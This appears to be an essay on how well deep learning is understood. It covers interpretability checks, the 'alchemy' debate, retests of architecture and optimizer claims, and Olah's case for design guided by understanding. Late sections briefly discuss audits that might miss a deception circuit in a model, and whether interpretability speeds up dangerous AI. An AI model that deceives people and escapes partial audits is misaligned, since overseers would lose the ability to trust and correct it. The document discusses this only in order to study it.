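### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a network is understood. They trained one-layer, attention-only transformers to find the largest number in a list, then tried to prove how accurate the networks were.

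The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but with four numbers, each taking one of 64 values, there are nearly 17 million lists to run. If someone has noticed that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, they can write a proof that takes far less computation. They check, for each of the 4,096 pairs of values, that the larger one attracts more attention, and work out how much the rest of the network could interfere.

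A proof that skips calculations gives a weaker guarantee, because it must allow for the worst possible result of each one it skips. It might show only that the network is right at least, say, 80% of the time when the true figure is nearly 100%. A better explanation narrows this gap. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. If the explanation is wrong, the bound will be poor, however convincing it sounds to a person.

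Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. They also ran into an obstacle they call "structureless errors". Trained weights differ slightly from any neat description, and the differences follow no pattern. In practice the differences mostly cancel out, but a worst-case proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer, and the assumed errors grow through the calculation. This problem is likely to be worse in larger networks. Even on this small task, one part of the proof was hard to shorten, and the researchers learned nothing new about the networks from the proofs. They suggest replacing strict guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

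### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan makes thousands of measurements, so some will match any pattern by chance, and an analysis that doesn't correct for the number of comparisons can mistake those matches for real responses.

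*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from interpretability. Saliency maps (pictures of which pixels mattered), probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper's own demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews and an untrained copy of BERT, a language model from Google. Some of the model's internal measurements correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict this from the model's activations better than chance.

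A standard statistical correction removes the correlations, but the probe's success isn't due to chance. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can learn that the scrambled form of "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The information is there, but the network did nothing to work out the sentiment. Reporting that the network computes sentiment would be a mistake, because the experiment tested only whether a probe could find it.

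Researchers can address this problem with little extra work by applying the same method to the same architecture with random weights and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. For probes, the paper finds that this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many of the other effects much smaller. Researchers can also use narrower baselines, for example randomising a single block of layers to test whether the result depends on what that block learned.

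### Several explanations that all fit

Random baselines can't show which of two good explanations is right. For example, a larger network could contain both the earlier network A, which counts how many inputs are on, and network B, which compares them. It adds their outputs and answers "yes" if the total is above one half. On the four on/off inputs, it still gives the right answers if a researcher removes either A or B alone. Each is therefore a sufficient circuit but not a necessary one, and the two give incompatible accounts of how the larger network works. Removing one part at a time would suggest that neither matters.

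Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation met the field's usual criteria. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The researchers also started from candidate algorithms and looked for each inside the network. Several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in different places.

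Small logical functions may exaggerate the problem, because they have few inputs on which rival explanations could differ. A language model can receive vastly more inputs, but it also has far more parts from which to build rival explanations, and nobody can list all of those explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on language models in which other components took over after researchers removed one, so language models can have redundant components too, as toy networks do.

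When there is too little data to choose between explanations, the paper recommends restricting what counts as an explanation, for instance by preferring smaller ones. When a network actually has several routes to an answer, the paper suggests more varied interventions, such as removing A and B together or running the network on inputs where the two disagree.

One could reply that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. *The Dead Salmons* largely takes this view, treating explanations as simplified models that people should judge by how well they answer particular questions. Counting and comparing are equally good answers to a question about the four on/off inputs, but not equally good answers to one about inputs the network wasn't trained on.

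### Which findings hold up

The algorithm recovered from the modular addition network passes nearly all of these tests. The five frequencies are necessary and sufficient, which rules out a backup mechanism that uses the others. Snapshots from training also serve as a baseline, much as a random network would. During the first 1,400 steps, while the network was memorising, versions of it restricted to the five frequencies did badly across all the pairs, which shows that the network doesn't pass this test when the algorithm is absent.

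Nanda and colleagues also used their explanation to see what they could not have seen in the accuracy scores: the dial method developed gradually between steps 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The apparent jump came afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. But they could not predict when the jump would happen, and their measurements work only for this task.

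The finding also describes particular networks, and others trained on the same task may work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which other training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums. One-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which for 113 numbers would be 56 frequencies instead of five.

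The two-step induction circuit is about as secure, since it is visible in the weights and gives a precise prediction about text that no model has seen. The explanation of the curve detectors holds for shape. In Claude, the Texas step passed a test on the real model that changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which a meaningless set of features would be very unlikely to do. But there is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips this step, and the result covers only one kind of question.

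Findings that rest only on a readable label or a probe's accuracy are much less secure, because networks with random weights can also yield readable labels and accurate probes. Findings about a circuit are also much less secure if nobody has compared it with a random circuit of equal size. A researcher can make that comparison in an afternoon on a small model, whereas the analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work for a one-layer network with one task.

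## The charge that deep learning is alchemy

Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in December 2017 at NIPS, the field's main conference, in a talk accepting the test-of-time prize that he and Benjamin Recht had won for an older paper. He complained that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well for reasons few people understood. Alchemists had made useful discoveries too, he said, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches were a fine way to cure diseases (quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*). "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," Rahimi wrote, but he thought AI had become too important to society to build that way.

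### What Rahimi and Recht asked for

The talk's examples were mostly about training. In one, a change in how some software rounded numbers ruined a training run. Two others came from public reports of problems with TensorFlow, Google's software for building networks. They showed that adding the same numbers in a different order could lead gradient descent to a very different result. Order matters because computers round after each addition. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In another example, gradient descent failed to settle at a low point of the loss even in a two-layer network.

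Some of these examples were weaker than they looked. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht reported that a colleague had found the cause of the rounding failure. The training run used Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average, v, of each weight's squared slopes and uses it to set the size of the steps:

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × slope²

The new rounding turned β₂ from 0.999 into 1, so v stayed at its starting value of zero and the program divided by zero. This was an ordinary software bug. Another colleague thought the two-layer example was unrealistically hard because its condition number, which compares how strongly a problem responds in its most and least sensitive directions, was 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht reran it with a condition number of 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour.

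The addendum also explained that by rigor they meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to work as experimental physicists do, using controlled experiments to explain a complex system, and complained that experiments in the field had come to mean beating benchmarks. They did not want anyone to invent less. Live Science reports that in 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed specific habits, such as deleting the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works.

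### Did working machines come before theory?

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had the theory, as with the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane, radio and the computer. He wrote that attacking the field for its missing theory was like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years for lack of a proof that training would converge, although in practice it did.

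The steam engine supports LeCun's main point. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, Watt invented his separate condenser in 1765, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics only in 1824. But Watt improved the engine through measurement rather than by trying variants until one ran better. While repairing a small model of Newcomen's engine, he measured how much steam it used and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder, which cooled on every stroke. He then condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Rahimi and Recht were asking for simple experiments like this one, which Watt ran without a general theory.

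Engineers can get a long way without a theory, but LeCun's examples of radio and the computer are weaker evidence of this because theory came first in both. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism predicted radio waves in the 1860s, about two decades before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

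In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted that alchemical methods are important and speed up the work. He described the problem as one of teaching, because newcomers see entire models working and have no small building blocks to learn from. He wanted people with good intuitions to pass them on as simple experiments and theorems.

LeCun had compared sticking to well-understood methods to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He agreed that a rigid demand for theory can hold back useful methods, but added that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, can sensibly start where the light is and work outwards.

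In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár accepted using methods that have no theory behind them, but objected to evaluating them without rigor. Researchers often run many experiments to get a new idea to work and then report the best-looking result, which resembles testing many hypotheses and publishing only the one that succeeded. Huszár had also found theoretical flaws in two popular methods and was told that they still worked in practice. He thought it was still a problem if a method worked for some reason other than the stated one.

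Huszár's distinction helps to separate four faults that the word "alchemy" covers. People may have no explanation for why a method works, or they may have a wrong one. Their experiments may be too poorly controlled to show whether the method caused the improvement. Or the improvement may disappear when someone changes the size of the model, the software or the training settings.

### Batch normalization and its failed explanation

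Rahimi also talked about batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy had introduced in 2015. It takes each neuron's values across a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Two learned numbers then rescale and shift the results. Networks with batch normalization train faster and more reliably, and by 2018 most builders used it by default.

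Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", the drift in a layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Normalization was supposed to hold the mean and spread of those inputs steady.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by putting the drift back. They trained an image network without batch normalization, with it, and with it followed by random noise whose mean and spread changed at every step. The noisy network's layer inputs were less stable than the plain network's, but it trained much better than the plain network and almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization. The same amount of noise was enough to stop the plain network from training at all.

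Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much each layer's slopes changed after the earlier layers had taken their step, because the original explanation could still hold if the important drift were in something other than the mean and spread. Networks with batch normalization had as much of this drift as networks without it, and sometimes more.

Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the slope at one point remains a good guide over a longer step and training can safely move faster. Early in training, slopes were nearly 100 times more predictable with batch normalization. Other ways of normalizing activations gave similar smoothness and performance, even though they made the inputs drift more than in a plain network.

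The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. The noise experiment directly changed the supposed cause and left the benefit almost intact. The smoothness measurements mostly show that smoothness and faster training occur together, although Santurkar and colleagues also proved that batch normalization makes the loss smoother under certain conditions.

*Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that internal covariate shift had no precise definition, which made the idea hard to disprove. According to *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt had also observed that nobody had rigorously shown that internal covariate shift explained the success of batch normalization. The field had largely accepted this explanation for three years, although one fairly simple experiment could have cast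 doubt on it.

### The gated layer's missing explanation

Shazeer did not explain why his gated layers helped, but his experiment suggests that most of the benefit comes from multiplying two results together, whatever nonlinear function goes with it. Replacing the ReLU with either of two other nonlinear functions, without a gate, did not lower the final loss. A gated version with no nonlinear function lowered it from 1.677 to 1.648, about two-thirds of the improvement from the best version.

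*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* offers a reason why multiplication would help. For each pair of training examples, one can calculate how much a training step on one example changes the network's answer to the other. The results form a grid, and gradient descent is slow when the grid has a large condition number, κ. In the worst case, after t steps the loss is

loss after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × starting loss

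This formula guarantees that the loss falls a hundredfold within about 460 steps if κ is 100, and within 44 steps if κ is 10.

In a two-layer network, adding a gate multiplies each entry in the grid by a measure of how similar the two inputs are. Training on one example then interferes less with the answers to unrelated ones. For n random inputs, each a list of d numbers, κ falls from order n/d to order n/d². In experiments with an image transformer and GPT-2, gates mainly helped the networks fit their training data faster, and did little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

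This could be the missing explanation, and it fits the result for the gate with no nonlinear function. But the proof covers two-layer networks with random inputs, in a simplified regime where the grid barely changes during training. A transformer has many more layers, and its internal features change a lot as it learns.

### Retesting changes to the transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google asked why so few of the many proposed changes to the transformer had caught on in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt the proposals in one codebase and trained them with mostly identical settings. The baseline had 223 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. They ran the early part of training five times for each model to measure chance variation. They then tested the fully trained models on language understanding,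 summarization and question answering, and trained each design separately on translation.

Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 ended with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. Only seven of the 15 had the same number of parameters as the baseline: five gated layers, a simpler form of normalization, and a network with more but narrower layers. These counts slightly understate how many variants are useful, because some of the others were meant to save memory or computation and could be worth using even with a slightly higher loss. But most of the more elaborate architectures did worse than the baseline.

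Narang and colleagues considered several reasons for this. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied said they were correct. They also tried to improve one design, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 configurations. This lowered its loss after the first part of training from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. They concluded that improvements often depend on details of the original implementation. Several of the successful changes had been developed in the codebase they used for the test. Shazeer, a co-author, had tested his gated layers with the same model design and training task, so their success here was not fully independent evidence.

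Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed up on the 2021 retest in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes, most of which the earlier study had not covered. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens and compared their average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. Three runs of the baseline from different random starts gave a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

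Six changes improved the score by more than twice that amount. But with 19 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive even if none of the changes works. After correction for this, only two improvements remained. Zhao and colleagues then retrained some of the models with 3 billion parameters.

| Change to the baseline | Score at 1.2 billion (%) | Score at 3 billion (%) |
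|---|---|---|
| Softpick: sets below-average attention to zero | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| HybridNorm: moves some of the normalization | 49.0 | failed to train |
| Squared ReLU in place of gates | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| QK-Norm and GeGLU: normalizes attention's inputs and uses a different gate | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| None (baseline) | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| Sigmoid attention | 32.2 | 31.9 |

HybridNorm is a clear case of fragility. It passed the strict test at the smaller size but broke down in all three attempts at the larger one, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known problem: normalizing after a layer lets signals grow too large in deep networks. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the suspected cause, and the overall size of the slopes had looked normal before the failure.

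The paper's title is more pessimistic than its results. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, including two whose results in the smaller test could not be distinguished from chance. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they are. Still, the differences are several times the variation at the smaller size. A change that fails a strict statistical test may still help, especially when researchers have run it only once.

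Shazeer's gates beat the ordinary ReLU in 2020, but the squared ReLU suggests they may not be the only way to get the benefit. The baseline had gated layers, and replacing those layers with ungated neurons that square their output worked at least as well with the same number of parameters.

Small changes to the architecture may also matter less than the number of papers about them suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the innovations it tested together improved training efficiency by a factor of less than ten. Two larger changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the move from an older architecture, the LSTM, to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The estimate depends on extrapolating to much larger models.

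### Faster optimizers and weak baselines

AdamW, a variant of Adam, has long been the standard optimizer for language models. By 2025, many papers had claimed that an alternative was 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of the alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speedup by comparing how much training data each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

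They found that many earlier comparisons had used a weak baseline. Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model twice as fast. An optimizer could therefore have appeared to double the speed of training even if it was no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer, including AdamW, by changing one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. For larger models they retuned only the settings that mattered most, and for the largest they predicted those settings from a fitted formula. Tuned this way, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage of the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. On ten tests of ability, the largest model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%, and the largest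 trained with Muon, one of the fastest alternatives, averaged 67.0%.

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because the loss falls slowly as computation increases. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates that the loss is proportional to computation raised to a power as close to zero as −0.05. With that exponent, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 2% ÷ 0.05 = 40% in computation, so a slightly poor learning rate can look like a large difference between optimizers.

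Qiu and colleagues also dispute that the advantage has to shrink. They used a rule derived from theory to adjust the learning rate to the model's width, and reduced another setting, the weight decay, as the model grew wider. Muon and two related optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. The decline that Wen and colleagues measured may therefore have come partly from their settings. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, used a version of Muon, but this does not show how much faster it was.

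Even careful benchmarks can disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also tuned its optimizers extensively, but according to Wen and colleagues it ranked AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon. They suspect that the main cause is batch size, because that study did most of its tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while they used at least 400,000. Results can also depend on how researchers measure speedups. *ARO* (2026), which compares optimizers on models with up to 8 billion parameters, warns that measuring the time to a target loss can overstate a speedup if the new optimizer starts lowering its learning rate earlier than AdamW does.

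The most recent retest, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), covers more than language. It reports results from AlgoPerf, a benchmark of nine tasks that include translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical images. Each of the 13 entries had to use the same settings for all nine tasks, except for batch size. The winner, a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule, reached the target on six.

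The entry in second place was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average to AdamW. The entrants had set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000, so it never had much effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded that the entry had done well because it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slow average came twelfth, with less than half the score. If they had looked only at the ranking, they might have credited the new mechanism with the entry's success, which is the mistake Huszár had warned about.

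Muon's result was also fragile. It came sixth under the official rules, but would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier. One version of Muon scored 0.42, while another, written in different software and with different settings, scored 0.28. The settings accounted for most of the difference. When Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings for each of four optimizers, 71% failed by their standard for Muon and 70% for NAdamW, an established variant of AdamW.

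### Which of these faults reading the weights could cure

Poor controls have little to do with the opacity of networks. A researcher can find out that AdamW's learning rate is too low by trying a higher one, and can measure chance variation by repeating the run. Even someone who understood every weight in two trained models would need to tune both optimizers equally well and compare them to say which was faster. The optimizer studies give clearer evidence of poor controls than of the other three faults, and Rahimi and Recht's demand for better experiments addresses this fault directly.

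Researchers also find fragility when they repeat an experimental comparison at another size or in other software. An explanation could help predict where a method will break, but it need not involve the meaning of any weight. In AlgoPerf, for example, the winning optimizer keeps one version of the weights for calculating slopes and another for the finished model. In an earlier entry, batch normalization's means and spreads came from the first version but were used to test the second, and the mismatch stalled training on an image network. The developers fixed this by recalculating the means and spreads for the second version, without asking what any neuron detected.

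Reading the weights can help supply or correct an explanation of what a finished network does, but the explanations for batch normalization and gated layers are about what happens during training. Santurkar and colleagues looked inside their networks to measure the spread of activations and the size of slopes, and they didn't have to interpret any features to do so.

Sigmoid attention is a better candidate for reading. An ordinary attention layer gives tokens weights that add up to 1, whereas sigmoid attention scores each token separately. In the retest by Zhao and colleagues, this change raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. They suggest that Softpick succeeds where sigmoid attention fails because it can still concentrate on one earlier token, which a model must do to look something up in a text. Researchers could test this by looking in both trained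 models for induction heads, which copy from earlier text. If the model with sigmoid attention has none, that would suggest that any replacement for ordinary attention needs to preserve the ability to copy.

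## The argument that understanding should come before design

In 2019, Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, argued that researchers with much better tools could find out why their models work and use that knowledge to improve them. He calls this deliberate design, and checking a model with sigmoid attention for induction heads would be a small case of it. Evan Hubinger set out the argument in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), after long discussions with Olah. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

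### The steps of the argument

Hubinger does not number the steps, but they come to something like this:

1. Researchers mostly improve models by trying many techniques on benchmarks and keeping whatever scores well.
2. Good enough tools can show why a trained model behaves as it does.
3. Someone who knows why a model works can often tell which change would improve it.
4. The same knowledge shows where the model is likely to fail.
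5. Changes chosen this way can compete with changes that people or programs find by trial.

Conclusion: with much better tools, researchers could design models deliberately and would know more about how their designs fail.

People who build neural networks find it normal to know nothing about how their models work inside. Olah also expected that if they came to understand their models even partly, the remaining gaps would start to alarm them. He compared them to someone who has only ever seen people build bridges by piling up wood, and who may see nothing to worry about in a bigger pile. After watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, the same person would notice if nobody had analysed the next one.

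Olah wanted the field to work this way, with a large share of researchers cataloguing the circuits in existing networks instead of building new ones. Career incentives discouraged this because machine learning departments hired and promoted people for papers that set benchmark records. He had helped found a journal, *Distill*, so that explanations of networks would count as ordinary publications. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, thought the rewards for such work were still too small for the effort it took.

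There is plenty of evidence for the first premise, but the second was a bet. Olah compared reading a network to recovering a program's source code, and accepted that the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He also expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, up to about human ability, because weak networks can't form complete concepts and rely on confused ones. Beyond that level, he thought their concepts might become sharp but alien. Filan found little evidence for this. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 has since given it some support, but describing neurons is only part of explaining why a model behaves as it does.

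The third premise, that knowing why a model works tells people what to change, is the most doubtful. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that understanding a trained model's weights is different from understanding why an architecture or a learning rate is a good choice. Byrnes expected researchers to work out good design choices in any case, but thought people would learn to read trained models only if they made it a priority.

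In a reply to Hubinger's post, Olah wrote that most experiments give a researcher only one or two bits of feedback, such as whether the loss went up or down. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a model's weakness could have any of 1,024 equally likely causes, a researcher who learns one bit per experiment needs at least ten experiments to identify the right one. Looking inside the model might identify it in one experiment, if what the researcher sees there is relevant to the cause.

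Olah's example was a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curved surfaces in three dimensions, all of which form in one part of the network. Someone who wanted the network to handle such surfaces better might add neurons there. But while his team was working this out, he wrote, someone else "randomly added a bunch of new layers", tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. The example shows how understanding a network could guide its design, though this may matter little when changes are easy to try.

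### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that understanding should come before design can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that design cannot become principled until interpretability matures. Zeiler and Fergus came close to making this claim in 2013, and Goodfire makes a version of it about controlling what a model learns. The weak claim is that better interpretability tools would make design principled sooner. Olah's argument supports only the weak claim, because it shows that reading networks would help but does not rule out other ways to make design principled.

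Testing either claim requires a definition of "principled." A design rule could reasonably be called principled if it correctly predicts how a change will affect models that were not used to find the rule.

If the strong claim is true, no such rule will come from loss curves, the size of slopes or the mathematics of training alone. Good rules should appear only after people have learned to read networks well, so one clear exception would refute the claim as a statement about design in general. Rapid progress would not refute it, because trial and error can be fast. Goodfire already concedes one exception by exempting scaling laws, which guide the important choice of how large a model to train and on how much data.

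If the weak claim is true, people who have read part of a model will sometimes find a useful change in fewer experiments than people who haven't, and this will happen more often as the tools improve. This claim is much harder to refute, because a supporter can always blame a failure on immature tools. A fair test would also have to count the effort spent on reading. If one reading leads to a better design and a hundred lead nowhere, publishing only the success would mislead readers in the way Huszár complained that ordinary machine learning papers do.

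### Competition from search

Olah named neural architecture search as the main rival to principled design. In this method, a program proposes many architectures, trains them and keeps the best, and nobody needs to know why they work. Olah called this method and the field's ordinary practice "formidable competitors" and saw a big gap between their effectiveness and that of principled design. His best example of principled design succeeding was the removal of checkerboard patterns from generated images, which helped models do what people intended more than it raised benchmark scores.

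Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied that people overrate random assembly in AI because they don't see all the attempts that fail. That is a good reason to think search is wasteful, but it can still work better than reading networks if each attempt is cheap. Reading should therefore be most likely to beat search for the largest models, which even rich companies can train only a few times. Builders can avoid the expense by testing changes on small models first, though the results don't always carry over to larger ones, as HybridNorm showed.

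A more basic objection is that AI can become capable without anyone understanding it. Hubinger pointed to evolution, which produced general intelligence by blind search. Sharkey and colleagues, who want more interpretability research, also accept this. They still expect that research to lead to more efficient architectures, although developers had so far applied few of its tools to real systems.

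This objection doesn't refute either claim, because both are about whether design is principled, not whether it produces capable models. But it weakens the commercial case for understanding. If trial and error keeps producing better models, a company has little reason to pay for understanding unless it values something else, such as knowing when a model will fail. The fourth premise may therefore matter more than the third.

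### Would it speed up dangerous AI?

If deliberate design works very well, it could help people build powerful AI before they know how to make it safe. Hubinger reports that Olah recognized this risk and was willing to bet that the benefits outweighed it. If deliberate design works better than automated search, AI advances faster, but researchers also move towards understanding their models, which Olah expected to help a great deal with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If automated search works better, interpretability neither speeds up AI nor changes the field in this way, but people can still use it to check finished models.

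The bet assumes that gains in capability and in understanding will spread together, but the gains in capability might spread further. A company can copy a better design that somebody else found by reading a network, and go on building models it doesn't understand. Builders adopted Shazeer's gated layer without an explanation of why it works, and they could adopt a well-explained layer without studying the explanation.

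A commenter called Raemon worried that a little understanding could be worse than none, because opaque methods might never produce general intelligence, while moderately well-understood designs might produce it without being reliable enough to be safe. Hubinger thought this unlikely, since evolution had produced general intelligence without understanding it and opaque methods were already quite powerful. He also argued that even if interpretability opened a shorter path to AGI, people would benefit if that path were safer than the previous shortest one.

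Shah argued that in nearly every technical field, people build useful things by understanding how the parts work and putting them together on purpose. He saw the direct effect of understanding AI better as helping people build systems that do what they want. Raemon's scenario also requires assumptions about a dangerous middle range and which side of it the field is on, and Shah gives less weight to effects that depend on long chains of assumptions. He added that if the middle range existed and people had to pass through it, they would be in trouble whatever they did, unless they could cross it very quickly or in secret.

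Events since 2019 have mostly supported Hubinger on the factual point. Builders have made models far more capable while understanding little of what is inside them, so a lack of understanding has not been the barrier that Raemon's scenario requires. Olah's reason for being relaxed is less secure. He expected interpretability to bring other benefits well before it sped up AI, and said he would be more cautious if it were already speeding up AI. He had also asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all wanted it to show them how to improve their models. The field would therefore probably start to take interpretability seriously at about the time it began to speed up AI.

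Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can also create false confidence. An audit might cover 30% of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception, when the circuit is in the other 70%. In his bridge analogy, Olah expected builders who understood part of a model to worry about the rest, but these auditors would be reassured by what they had seen.

Barez and colleagues give the example of the matrix explanation that Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 for small networks that combine permutations. The next year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues called that explanation incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues showed that both had left something out. Both explanations were careful work on tiny networks, and the gaps were not obvious to the researchers who proposed them. But other researchers cared enough to look for the gaps and found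 them within two years, which is roughly the culture Olah wanted.

### How much understanding to aim for

If the strong claim is true and nobody ever learns to read large networks well, design will remain trial and error. Under the weak claim, a partial reading might be enough to improve a design. By 2025 researchers disagreed sharply about how much understanding was achievable.

Amodei set the most optimistic timetable. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he called "MRI for AI". Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so on his own dates powerful AI might well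 arrive before this diagnostic method. He proposed more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He hoped the export controls would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability.

Amodei compares using interpretability to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again. This is closer to checking a finished model than to designing one, and Olah had also ranked checking models above deliberate design among the benefits of interpretability. A scan might show that a model tends to deceive people, but not which change to its training would prevent this.

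The following month, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the field should expect this effort to fail. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is a similar mistake to explain an AI model through its neurons and circuits. They also make an argument about compression much like Lillicrap and Kording's. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. An explanation that short must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

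The compression argument counts against the hope of explaining a model in one paragraph. It counts less against Olah's view, since he expected an explanation as long as an operating system's code, which engineers understand one part at a time. But a designer with such an explanation would still have to find the relevant part.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed, including DeepMind's 2023 attempt to find a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The work took months, and the components it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh on the scientific findings, since the algorithm for modular addition and the induction circuit have held up well, but it is much more accurate about practical benefits.

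They recommend working from the top down, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, known as representation engineering, so he has a stake in the comparison. Barez and colleagues report that patterns found with one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

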